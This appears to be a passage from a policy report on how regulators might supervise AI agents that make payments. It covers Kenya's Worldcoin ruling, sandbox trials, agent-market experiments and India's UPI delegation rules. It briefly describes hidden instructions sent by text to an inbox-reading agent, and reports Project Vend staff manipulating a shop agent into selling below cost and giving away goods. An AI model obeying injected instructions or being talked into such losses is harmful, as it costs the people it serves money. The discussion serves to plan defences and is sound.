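- people had not consented freely, because the tokens put pressure on them to agree and they did not understand the risks;
- there was no evidence that Worldcoin had met the conditions for sending data abroad;
- nobody had approved the Orb as communications equipment.

The judge gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner's office later said that Worldcoin had erased all the iris scans from 2023, according to RegTech Africa's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans’ biometric data after court ruling*, and Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion. Outsiders cannot fully verify the deletion without access to the companies' servers and backups.

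The order also covered only the biometric data. Tools for Humanity had told the data office in 2022 that the first phase of its project was for machine learning. If the company trained a model on Kenyan scans, erasing the scans would not remove what the model had learned from them.

The order came 21 months after Worldcoin's public launch and almost four years after its first scans. Enforcement still stopped the collection and, as far as anyone can tell, got the scans destroyed. It could do less for people whose employers had heard about their debts from a lending app, because deleting a contact list does not undo a disclosure already made.

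### What an AI agent would read

An AI payment agent could use nearly all the data the lending apps took. The grocery customer's agent would work better if it had access to three kinds of data, though it does not strictly need all the data of each kind.

The AI agent does not have to see the balance to find out whether a payment will go through, because the mobile money provider already knows the balance and can accept or refuse the payment.

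Past purchases are more useful. An AI agent with records showing that the household buys five apples a week is less likely to order fifty. But the same records can also reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a religion. A list of recent grocery orders would be enough for this task, and the rest of the payment history could stay with the provider.

A customer's messages are the most tempting data source for an AI agent and the most dangerous. They contain receipts, delivery times and M-Pesa confirmations, so an agent with access to the inbox can get this information without an agreement with any shop or payment company. But they also contain security codes and the words of other people, who have not agreed to let the agent read them. Anyone who knows the customer's number can also send a text with hidden instructions for the agent to follow.

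In the Worldcoin case, the High Court of Kenya held that people must consent separately to each processing operation, and that a single consent cannot cover "a broad and indefinite range" of activities. A mandate for an AI agent to buy groceries would therefore not allow the provider to use the customer's messages for advertising or to train a model. The data office had also objected to Worldcoin's legal basis because less intrusive methods could achieve the same aim. It could raise the same objection to an AI agent that reads a whole inbox to find one receipt.

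The ruling's implications for rewards are less clear. If tokens worth KSh 7,000 made consent invalid, cashback offered to customers who share their messages may do so too. The sums would probably be smaller and the data less sensitive than an iris scan, so a court could well decide differently.

### Which powers reach a provider abroad

The Data Protection Act applies to companies abroad that process the data of people in Kenya, but the authorities may be unable to enforce it against an AI provider with no office, staff or equipment in the country.

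| Power | What happened with lenders and Worldcoin | Reach over an AI provider with nobody in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Registration with the data office | Two of Worldcoin's four foreign companies registered, after the office had written to them | Applies, but relies on the provider coming forward |
| Rules on sending data abroad | The court found no evidence that Worldcoin had complied | Applies, if the office learns of the transfer |
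| Fines | Small, and apparently seldom collected | Difficult to collect, and at most 1% of turnover |
| Suspension | Stopped the Orb scans within days | There are no premises to close or devices to seize |
| Court order to delete data | Worldcoin complied, according to the data office | Depends on the provider taking part or a foreign court helping |
| Central bank licence | Required for digital lenders | Applies only if the provider's own service counts as lending or payments |

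The court order looks like the most promising of these, but it depended on Worldcoin taking part in the case. Serving court papers on a company outside Kenya normally requires the court's permission. The judge accepted service on Worldcoin's representatives and lawyers in Nairobi because they had filed a defence and attended hearings without objecting. A provider that had no representatives in Kenya and ignored the case would be much harder to bring before a judge, and supervising any deletion would be harder still.

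Authority inside Kenya is also still divided. *Fintech 2026* (Ndolo, Wagacha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mobile company offering payments answers to the communications regulator, the central bank, the competition authority and the tax authority for different parts of its business. It also answers to the data office. The central bank has the greatest practical control over AI agents because it can stop a licensed mobile money provider from launching a product. It could refuse to let M-Pesa connect to AI agents until Safaricom had limited the data those agents receive.

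The lending apps got around that kind of control by having customers let them read M-Pesa confirmations on their phones, so they did not need Safaricom's permission to see the payments. An AI agent could do the same. The app store's operator may be best placed to prevent this. In 2023 Google barred personal loan apps from reading users' contacts in every country where its store offered such apps.

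## What sandbox trials can and cannot show

Kenya's central bank could keep AI agents off M-Pesa until it knew more about how they behave. A trial is the obvious way to find out, but people use "sandbox" to mean two quite different kinds of trial.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms sell a new product to real customers on limited terms and under observation. Because the trial involves real money, officials can learn whether customers understand the product, whether refunds arrive and whether the firm's records are useful. In a technical test, researchers put an AI agent in a simulated market with invented customers, shops and money. They can repeat one purchase a thousand times, or fill the market with dishonest sellers, without hurting anyone. But the invented customers have only the preferences the researchers gave them, and they don't face real hardship, such as being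 unable to pay rent, when a refund is late.

### How firms enter and leave a regulatory sandbox

Kenya's Capital Markets Authority (CMA Kenya) opened a sandbox in March 2019, almost three years after it began researching the idea. The sandbox covers investment products, not payments, but CMA Kenya (2024) describes the procedure in detail, and a payments sandbox would need most of the same steps.

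An applicant pays KSh 10,000 (under US$100). It must be a Kenyan company, or already be in the sandbox of a foreign regulator that has a mutual recognition agreement with CMA Kenya. Officials reply within 14 days, check the directors' backgrounds and watch a full demonstration. They turn away firms whose technology is unfinished or that have no contracts with essential suppliers. The applicant also submits a test plan, which sets out:

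- the question the trial should answer, and how the firm will measure the result;
- limits on the trial, such as the number of customers or the value of their transactions;
- how long the trial will last;
- what the firm will do for customers if the product fails.

A test can run for 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. Each month the firm reports its figures, any fraud or breakdowns, what it did about complaints, and any planned changes to its management or business. Officials also inspect its premises. At the end, CMA Kenya can grant a licence, issue a letter of no objection, write new rules or refuse to let the firm continue.

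Two practices in CMA Kenya's sandbox would cause trouble for AI agents. When some firms changed their product too much during the test, CMA Kenya stopped them and asked for a new application. An AI agent can change that much when its developer updates the model. CMA Kenya also turned away products that mixed investment with banking or insurance if the investment part could not run on its own. Software that shops, pays and reads a customer's messages would concern several authorities, so a sandbox run by one of them might have to reject it.

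### Results in Kenya, Sierra Leone and Ghana

By mid-2024 CMA Kenya had received 42 applications and admitted 16 firms. Nine had completed their tests and were selling to the public, and seven tests had ended early. (The chief executive's foreword gives 15 admissions, but its nine exits, seven discontinued tests and three still running add up to 19.)

Six of the successful firms had signed up about 900,000 investors between them. More than 700,000 of them had signed up for one product, a money market fund offered to M-Pesa customers in partnership with Safaricom. The fund was probably popular more because of Safaricom's reach than because of the sandbox.

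The tests did help officials write rules. A crowdfunding platform entered the sandbox in July 2019, and officials learned from it that crowdfunding could overlap with digital lending and hide who was providing the money. Crowdfunding regulations followed in September 2022, just over three years later. M-Pesa's took more than seven years, though rules for one type of investment are easier to write than rules for a national payment system.

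CMA Kenya's statistics also record no complaints. If that figure includes customer complaints, it is surprisingly low for services with hundreds of thousands of users. Unhappy customers may have complained to the firms instead, or may not have known that the regulator was running a trial.

Sierra Leone is a harder case because its central bank has fewer resources. Massally and Duff's *What Can We Learn from Sierra Leone's New Regulatory Sandbox* describes the country as a fragile state where fewer than 20% of adults had a financial account in 2017. The Bank of Sierra Leone admitted its first four firms in May 2018, with a dedicated team drawn from several departments. The bank's *Deep Dive on Quality Assessment of DFS* (2025) reports that eight firms had left the sandbox with full licences by July 2025, little more than one a year, and that 19 were still in it.

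In *Digital Financial Services in Sierra Leone*, Smith and Sesay (2022) evaluated a $1.51 million UN Capital Development Fund project to support digital finance in the country. The central bank told them that its greatest problem was too few staff, not their expertise. The project had trained eight of the bank's employees, mostly online, but departures from some departments threatened the bank's ability to apply the new rules. By 2025 the bank listed staff expertise among its challenges. The project's budget is not a good guide to the cost of the sandbox, because it also paid for publications and grants to firms, and 61% of the spending went on the UN fund's own salaries.

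The evaluation also gives a reason not to judge a sandbox by how fast the market grows. Active digital finance accounts in Sierra Leone rose from 1.4 million to 2.2 million during 2020, but Smith and Sesay thought it unlikely that better regulation or new financial technology firms were the main cause. The pandemic had increased the need for cashless payments.

Ghana's central bank has used its sandbox to test draft rules. In January 2026 it admitted six firms dealing in virtual assets, such as cryptocurrencies, for one year, according to Graphic Online's *Six fintech firms cleared to test virtual asset frameworks under BoG sandbox*. According to Atinka Online's *BoG Boosts Innovation With New Fintech Sandbox Entrants*, the bank stressed that admission is not a licence and that it can withdraw approval from firms that perform badly. Worldcoin's registration certificate in Kenya shows why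 that warning was sensible.

### What a sandbox costs

The best figures on cost date back to 2019, when CGAP and the World Bank surveyed 31 regulators in 28 countries about sandboxes and similar schemes. CGAP's *Running a Sandbox May Cost Over $1M, Survey Shows* reports that the schemes had between 1 and 25 full-time staff and cost anywhere from $25,000 to over $1 million. Some regulators counted salaries and others did not, so the low figures may leave out the biggest expense. About three quarters used existing employees, usually from the departments that supervised banks or payments. For a small authority, the main burden may therefore be that those employees have less time for inspections.

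According to CGAP's technical guide, three to five people are enough for most sandboxes. If a team of four supervised Sierra Leone's 19 firms under Kenya's reporting rules, each person would have about five reports to review a month. That is manageable for reports on a savings app. For an AI agent, someone would also have to compare a sample of mandates with what the software bought, and few supervisors have staff who have done that before.

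It is much less clear what the money achieves for customers. According to CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion*, almost 70% of the 23 regulators with sandboxes had safeguards for customers during tests, so about seven apparently had none. The best-known statistical study of a sandbox, by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that admission to the UK's scheme helped firms raise capital. That is useful for judging whether a sandbox helps young companies, but the study did not measure harm to customers, and investors may well fund a firm that treats its customers badly.

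### The UK's tests of AI in live markets

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, has two schemes for testing AI. The Supercharged Sandbox offers data and computing power to firms still experimenting. When the FCA launched AI Live Testing, it said the scheme was for firms ready to use AI in live markets.

Eight firms joined the second round of the FCA's AI Live Testing in April 2026, including Barclays, UBS and the payments company GoCardless. Their projects cover credit scores, money-laundering checks and payments made by AI agents ("agentic payments"), but the FCA (2026) did not say which firm was testing what. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical help. The FCA has not yet published findings on agent payments. The tests are due to finish by the end of 2026, and it plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

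The FCA has been reluctant to write rules specifically for AI. In *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, a speech from the same week as the announcement, it promised "no new rules". But Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reports that the regulator will consider whether payments regulation needs to change to support AI agents. These positions are compatible because the FCA could revise the rules on how customers authorise payments without creating separate rules for AI.

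Robin Newnham, head of policy analysis at the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, recommends supervised testing for risky new uses of AI, scaled to what the supervisor can manage. Consumer protection has relied heavily on complaints and compensation after harm has occurred. Newnham argues that both will work less well with AI agents, because harm can happen faster, affect more people and be harder to trace to whoever is responsible.

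A small authority could save money by waiting for the FCA's evaluation instead of running its own trial. CGAP's *What Should We Realistically Expect from Regulatory Sandboxes* notes that regulators often look abroad when another country has already tested a product. But a trial by a large British bank with an outside specialist would reveal little about a start-up whose supervisor has four payment specialists, or about customers who give instructions in Swahili or Krio.

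### Experiments with AI agents that spend money

Researchers have already published results from their own experiments. The largest simulation here comes from Microsoft, where Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. All of them were invented, and an AI agent represented each one. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one. The researchers ran every experiment five times and scored each purchase with a formula:

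customer's gain = V × F − P

V is what the purchase is worth to the customer if it meets all their requirements, and the researchers set it at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. P is the price. Suppose a customer wants flautas at a restaurant with live music. Flautas cost $11 on average, so the meal is worth $22 to the customer. The customer gains $12 if the AI agent buys that meal for $10, but loses $9 if the agent buys flautas for $9 at a restaurant without music. A payment system would record both as successful payments.

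When the AI agents received the three best matches for each request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with its GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. They also strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast response gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than better quality did.

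Newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that their market design contributed to the trouble with long lists. But the experiment shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal, even when every payment is within its limit and goes to a real seller.

The AI developer Anthropic tried something similar with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Each of 69 employees received a budget of $100 and told Anthropic's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy. Their AI agents then negotiated with each other for a week without asking for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

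Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave some employees a smaller and less capable model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38.

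The employees didn't notice that the weaker model was consistently getting them worse prices. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals at 4.05 and the weaker model's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one mixed market and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred their results from the weaker one. The participants were volunteers at an AI company who had probably thought about AI more than most shoppers. A regulator that counted complaints in this trial would have found no problem.

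Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), run with its partner Andon Labs, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that the model had made too many mistakes to run the shop. It had lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to sell things below cost.

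In the second phase, with newer models and better tools, weeks with a loss became rare. The shop did well with customers who dealt honestly, but staff could still talk the AI agent into bad decisions. It was also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Throughout, the AI agent had to check with a human before buying stock.

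Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. A payment firm that used one AI model to approve another's purchases could have the same problem, which is a good reason to keep spending limits in fixed rules. A fixed procedure also helped the shop most, by making the shopkeeper look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

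These trials have grown quickly. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco, which *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Vending Times, 2026) describes as a controlled experiment. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had expanded to several shops and cafés by June.

### What 3,000 clean payments prove

If a firm's AI agents make 3,000 payments in a sandbox and none goes wrong, a fault that affects one payment in several thousand could easily have gone undetected, so the trial does not show that the agents are safe.

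If each payment has the same chance p of failing, and one failure does not make another more likely, the chance of seeing no failures in n payments is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the highest value of p that would still produce a clean trial at least 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

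The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 payments, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trial can't rule out 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a service with a million payments a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. National services reach that scale, and M-Pesa was already averaging about 170,000 payments a day in 2008.

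| Payments without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 186, the number of deals in Project Deal | 1.6% | 16,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 52,000, or 1,000 customers paying once a week for a year | 0.006% | 58 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A sample of 3,000 is realistic for a sandbox. CMA Kenya's list of its tests shows that Moneto, a firm with an app for small investments, had 1,488 users, 3,750 deposits and 325 withdrawals partway through its trial. Even if all 3,750 deposits had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as 0.08%. The app later grew to 135,000 customers, about 90 times as many as at that point in the trial.

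A firm would need about 300,000 payments without a failure to confirm a failure rate as low as 0.001%, the Nigerian central bank's target for fraud. With 1,000 customers each paying once a week, that would take almost six years. After 3,000 payments with no failures, the highest plausible rate would be 0.1%, and a single failure among them would raise it to about 0.16%.

Unnoticed failures distort this result just as unreported fraud distorts Nigeria's figures, so the formula needs a similar correction:

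highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × share of failures noticed)

If customers noticed one mistake in ten, 3,000 payments with no reported mistakes would be consistent with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. Customers would surely notice an order of fifty apples, but they are much less likely to notice that they paid $2.45 too much, as Project Deal showed. A supervisor would do better to check a random sample of purchases against the customers' instructions than to wait for complaints.

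A trial of 3,000 payments is not always 3,000 separate tests. An AI agent might repeatedly misread orders in a language that few of the trial's customers speak. If a fault like that affects some customers every time and others never, the chance of detecting it depends on the number of customers. A trial with 100 customers making 30 payments each could finish without an error even if the fault affects 3% of customers.

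AI agents don't have to be perfect, since people also send money to the wrong number and buy things they don't need. A sandbox could compare AI agents with people by randomly choosing which customers get one, much as Annan randomly chose which Ghanaian localities got information about prices. That would be more useful than testing whether the software ever fails.

### Updates, attackers and crowds

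Even 300,000 payments without a failure are evidence only about the system that made them. Developers often replace or adjust their models, and a payment firm that rents a model from a foreign company may have little control over when that happens. If a firm made 3,000 payments over a year without a failure and the model changed every month, each version would have made only about 250. Based on those 250 payments alone, the highest plausible failure rate for the latest version would be 1.2%.

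That is too pessimistic if each version closely resembles the last, and new versions are often better, as in Anthropic's shop. But an update that improves most decisions can still introduce a new mistake. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that systems that continue to learn are difficult to validate because their behaviour keeps changing. CMA Kenya's rule that a changed product needs a new application would be too slow for monthly updates. It would be more practical to require the firm to tell the supervisor about each update and, because simulations are easy to repeat, to rerun a large set of simulated purchases before customers use the new version.

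Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation, because the rule of three assumes that payments after the launch will resemble those in the trial. A criminal who finds a weakness that ordinary customers would hit once in a million payments can use it thousands of times in a day. Few criminals will bother to attack a trial with 1,000 customers and small spending limits, so most attacks are likely to come after the sandbox has closed. The breach at Pegasus in Uganda, for example, came after the company had connected many banks and wallets.

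In Anthropic's Project Vend, the AI agent running a shop served honest customers well but was still vulnerable to people who tried to exploit it. Over time Anthropic's employees made fewer attempts, apparently because the novelty had worn off. If the company had counted only successful tricks, it might have concluded that the shop was becoming more secure. Instead it invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try, and they found new ways to get free goods. A sandbox therefore needs people whose job is to attack the AI agent, and a record of how many attempts they make.

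Problems can also arise when many AI agents act at once. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that automated systems may behave in highly correlated ways. If thousands of customers use the same model, a misleading product page could fool all their AI agents on the same afternoon. An average of 1,000 failures a day could then mean no failures on most days and several hundred thousand on one day, which would overwhelm a complaints office that could handle the average.

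Sellers will change their behaviour too. In a small trial, hardly any of a shop's customers are AI agents, so the shop has little reason to redesign its offers for them. Once agents are common, a shop may discover, as Bansal and colleagues did, that answering first can be worth far more than offering better quality. A small trial could not measure this effect because its shops would not yet be competing on speed. Simulated markets can measure it, at least roughly, because researchers can use AI agents as both buyers and sellers.

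### Limits that do not rely on the failure rate

A sandbox trial can test some things with only a few payments. The fixed rules that compare a proposed payment with the customer's mandate should give the same result every time, so testers can try payments just below and just above a $60 limit, a payment to the wrong kind of shop, and one under a mandate that expired yesterday. Officials can also ask the firm to stage mistaken orders, then time how long it takes to find the records and refund the customers. A small authority could do all of this without employing an AI specialist.

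The AI model's failure rate is harder to establish, so a supervisor could limit how quickly the service grows. Suppose the supervisor will accept ten failures a day. After 3,000 payments without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.1%, so the firm could make up to 10,000 payments a day. After 30,000 such payments, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.01%, and the limit could rise to 100,000. At 10,000 payments a day, the firm would reach 30,000 in about three days. But customers might not notice a wrong order until they read their monthly statement, so the supervisor would have to wait for late complaints before raising the limit. M-Pesa's growth was also monitored, but its monthly returns were not needed to establish an AI model's failure rate.

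A limit on volume would also protect customers if the estimate was wrong. With at most 10,000 payments a day and no payment above $60, customers could lose at most $600,000 a day, even if an attack or a bad update made every payment go wrong. The supervisor could require the firm to set that money aside before the trial began and, if customers lost money, to stop all payments by AI agents until it had refunded them.

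## India's plan to let AI agents pay through UPI

India's national payment network, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), already has spending limits of this kind, and India has been preparing to let AI agents pay within them. UPI moves money between bank accounts almost instantly. In a shop, the customer normally scans a QR code with a phone app, checks the amount and enters a PIN. IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026) reports that UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth ₹31.13 trillion (about $328 billion) in November 2026. Most were small, and the average was ₹1,259 (about $13), according to Free Press Journal's *UPI Hits Record 824 Million Daily Transactions In November* (2026).

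The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs UPI and writes the rules for the banks and payment apps that use it. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, must approve major changes such as payments by AI agents.

India has far more supervisory capacity than most of the countries discussed so far. The RBI has issued detailed security rules for banks and payment companies, and India is testing a platform through which banks share fraud warnings in real time. Eight banks were using it in September 2026 (Rao, 2026, *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds*). A central bank with four payment specialists could not build such a platform. But much of India's design for AI agents consists of limits that computers apply to every payment, and a small authority can copy these limits far more easily than it can hire investigators. Grant (2026), in *India’s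 UPI Could Add Agentic Payments for Everyday Transactions*, expects other countries to treat an Indian system as a blueprint.

Other countries will find it harder to copy UPI's large share of everyday payments. UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments by number in the first half of 2026, though only 9.6% by value, according to Prokerala's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026). A single set of rules at NPCI therefore covers most everyday payments. In a country with several separate mobile wallets, each provider would have to enforce the limits, and a customer could spend up to the full limit with each.

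### UPI Circle delegates the power to pay

NPCI created UPI Circle in August 2024 for people who still relied on cash because they did not manage a bank account of their own. An account holder can let up to five other people pay from the account. NPCI's *Introduction of “UPI Circle”* (2024) describes two versions. Under partial delegation, the added person starts a payment and the account holder completes it with a PIN. Under full delegation, the added person can pay alone, up to ₹5,000 (about $53) at a time and ₹15,000 (about $158) a month.

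In October 2025 NPCI opened UPI Circle to devices and software, with the same limits. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025), a commentary from an Indian law firm, describes the rules. For an AI agent, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The account holder's UPI app shows the software that wants access. The account holder approves it with two separate proofs of identity and sets its limits.
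2. A second bank, which connects the software to UPI and must first check its security, confirms the customer's phone number with a one-time code. It also records an identifier for the software or its user.
3. When the AI agent buys something, it sends a payment request with that identifier. The customer's own bank checks the identifier before any money leaves the account.
4. The payment appears in the customer's UPI app, where they can also change the limits or disconnect the software.

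During the first 24 hours, the AI agent can spend no more than ₹5,000 in total. It can pay only merchants in India, so a criminal who hijacks it cannot send the money to a friend and would have to pose as a merchant.

Some of the rules fit physical devices, such as televisions, better than AI models. Account holders must have their phone physically close to the new device when they link the two, and it is unclear how this applies to software running in a distant data centre. NPCI also allows only devices and software it has approved. Khaitan & Co pointed out in November 2025 that NPCI had not yet published a list of them. Dubey, another Indian lawyer, wrote in a later article, *UPI on Internet of Things*, that it was still unclear what would qualify.

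The most useful rule for other countries may be the one that identifies UPI Circle payments separately. NPCI told its members in 2024 that these payments would carry their own code in transaction files and have a separate line in settlement reports. A supervisor could use such a code to count AI agents' payments, but the code would have to distinguish software from people, which was unnecessary in the original version.

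UPI Circle is much weaker on who bears a loss. Dubey writes that liability for delegated payments stays with the account holder. The RBI limits customers' liability for unauthorised payments, but a customer who has linked an AI agent and set its limits will struggle to argue that its purchases were unauthorised. UPI Circle also comes with rules on compensation for failed transactions, which help when money leaves an account but never reaches the shop. They don't help when an agent places an unwanted order for fifty apples, because the payment itself went through.

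Dubey expects disputes about whether the customer authorised a payment, whether the software exceeded its authority, and whether the payment matched what the customer wanted. Bank records can settle many of these disputes, but they do not show what the customer wanted.

### Reserve Pay sets money aside

Reserve Pay works like a hotel's hold on a guest's card. The customer approves a sum for one merchant, such as ₹3,000 for an online grocer, and the bank blocks that amount in the customer's account. The grocer can then collect the price of each order from the blocked money, as many times as it likes, until the money runs out or the block expires. Razorpay, an Indian payments company, says a block can hold up to ₹10,000 and last up to 90 days.

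According to Cashfree's merchant guide, *Reserve Pay*, a shop can refund a single charge, release money it does not need or cancel the arrangement. The RBI originally proposed the idea for online shopping and buying securities, as Inc42's *UPI To Soon Have Single-Block-And-Multiple Debits Functionality* reported, so it was not designed for AI agents.

With Reserve Pay, the blocked money stays in the customer's own bank account until the merchant collects it. M-Pesa needed a trust account because Safaricom's customers handed over their cash in advance, which Reserve Pay customers don't do. A mobile money company could offer something similar by blocking part of a customer's wallet, but it would still need a trust account to back the wallet.

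| | UPI Circle, for software | Reserve Pay |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer approves | A piece of software that may pay from the account | A sum that one merchant may collect |
| Limit | ₹5,000 per payment, ₹15,000 a month | ₹10,000 per block |
| Who can receive money | Any merchant in India | The chosen merchant |
| When it ends | When the customer disconnects the software, or after six months without use | When the money runs out, after 90 days, or on cancellation |

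Reserve Pay and UPI Circle protect customers in different ways. Reserve Pay is safer, but it gives up much of what makes an AI agent useful. An agent with a Reserve Pay block at one grocer cannot move the order to a cheaper shop. To compare three shops and buy from any of them, it would need three blocks, which would lock up three times as much of the household's money. UPI Circle lets the agent buy anywhere, but this means it can also pay a misleading website anywhere in India.

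Reserve Pay also does not check where the goods go. A criminal who takes control of an AI agent could not redirect the blocked money, but might be able to order phones from a legitimate shop and have them sent to another address.

Not every customer can use Reserve Pay yet. The *UPI Reserve Pay (SBMD) FAQs* from Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, list Paytm, Navi and BHIM as supported apps, and PhonePe and Google Pay as "coming soon".

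### Pilots in 2025 and a private protocol in 2026

At the 2025 Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference in Mumbai, Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI announced a pilot that combined the two tools. Customers would find products by talking to ChatGPT and pay for them through UPI without leaving the conversation. Inc42's *GFF 2025* (2025) names Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank as the pilot's banking partners. Razorpay demonstrated purchases from the grocer Bigbasket and top-ups for the mobile network Vi, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UPI Meets ChatGPT in India’s Agentic Payments Pilot*.

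PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* describes the pilot as a private beta, open only to selected users. NPCI's rules for software on UPI Circle also restrict access to a small group at first, and NPCI decides when to open it to everyone. This is close to a regulatory sandbox, except that the network's operator runs it. NPCI knows the system better than any outside official could, but it also wants people to use UPI, so it is not a neutral judge of whether a pilot went well.

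In June 2026, without waiting for a national standard, Pine Labs launched P3P, which builds on UPI's existing mandates and lets an AI agent pay after a single approval. *Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, quotes the company's promise: "No human authentication. No interruption. No friction." The first business to use P3P was Gullak, whose customers can tell an AI agent to buy digital gold when it reaches a target price. This is an easy first use, because a target price is a fixed rule that ordinary software could follow. Its success would reveal little about how an AI agent handles a vague request such as "the usual groceries".

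### The proposed Unified Agent Protocol

On 1 September 2026 Reuters reported that India was preparing a national framework, the Unified Agent Protocol, that would let AI agents make small payments without customers having to approve each one. The report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the plan. NPCI has not published the protocol, so its details could still change.

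The protocol would build on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report. Customers would set rules for when and how much an AI agent may pay. Frequent, cheap purchases such as groceries would probably come first. Later, AI agents might respond to sales and discounts or carry out investment instructions at a chosen price. The sources expected four safeguards.

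- **Spending limits.** Banks currently cap a Reserve Pay block at ₹10,000, or $105.44, for up to 90 days. The sources said that both figures could change for AI agents.
- **Identity checks.** UPI already verifies the customer and the phone. The protocol would also establish that the AI agent is genuine and that the customer appointed it.
- **Audit trails.** Each payment would leave a record that someone could examine later.
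- **Liability.** NPCI planned rules on who pays when something goes wrong, but the sources gave no details.

The identity checks would add most to what India already has. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that AI agents would have to register before they could pay through UPI. NPCI could then disconnect a faulty or fraudulent agent even if its developer had no office in India. Kenya's data protection office can't control foreign AI companies this way because it has no network to remove them from.

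An audit trail that records the amount, the shop and the time would show whether an AI agent kept to its limits. To settle a dispute over an order for fifty apples, an investigator would also need the customer's original request and the order that the AI agent placed. Those records describe a household's life in some detail, so keeping them raises the same privacy problems that Kenya's lending apps caused.

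The plan must also comply with India's authentication rules. The RBI requires at least two proofs of identity for digital payments and, under a framework from 2025, lets banks add further checks when a payment looks risky. An AI agent that pays without asking for approval each time has to rely on the proof the customer gave when setting it up. A bank could ask for approval when the agent does something unusual, such as buying from a new shop at ten times the normal price. This would catch some errors with little effort, provided the bank did not ask so often that customers began to approve everything without looking.

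### The hold of September 2026

NPCI planned to launch the protocol at the Global Fintech Fest on Thursday 10 September 2026. Late on Wednesday it told the payments industry that the launch was on hold, according to Business Standard, which spoke to five people aware of the decision. The RBI had not given the protocol the clearance it needed. Two of the five expected NPCI to spend the next few months dealing with the concerns before asking for clearance again. NPCI did not answer the newspaper's questions.

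The reported concerns were user protection, the risks and liabilities when AI agents "go rogue", and governance standards for a new technology. One of the five people said existing rules assumed a human user, and that the industry needed enforceable guidelines before software could start and authorise payments.

These reasons come from anonymous sources in one newspaper, but they are plausible. The spending limits had been in use for some time, so banks already knew how to apply them. The liability rules were the part of the plan that nobody had described in public. If liability was the main obstacle, then a well-staffed central bank did not think it could postpone deciding who is liable, even with spending limits in place and a launch date announced. A smaller authority has even less reason to think that a spending cap is enough.

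NPCI did launch two other AI products that week, AiNxt and AtOM. Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026) describes them as tools for automating companies' internal work, so they are not a substitute for the protocol.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the RBI had cleared the protocol or that NPCI had set a new date. The hold did not ban AI agents, however. Business Standard listed P3P as a protocol that Pine Labs had already rolled out, and Mastercard and Visa are developing their own for India. While the national protocol is on hold, customers may therefore use private ones that register AI agents and handle complaints in different ways. Waiting is still sensible if these services remain small. But if one of them attracts millions of customers before the national protocol launches, NPCI could find it as hard to impose common rules as Kenya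 did with M-Pesa's rivals and cash agents.

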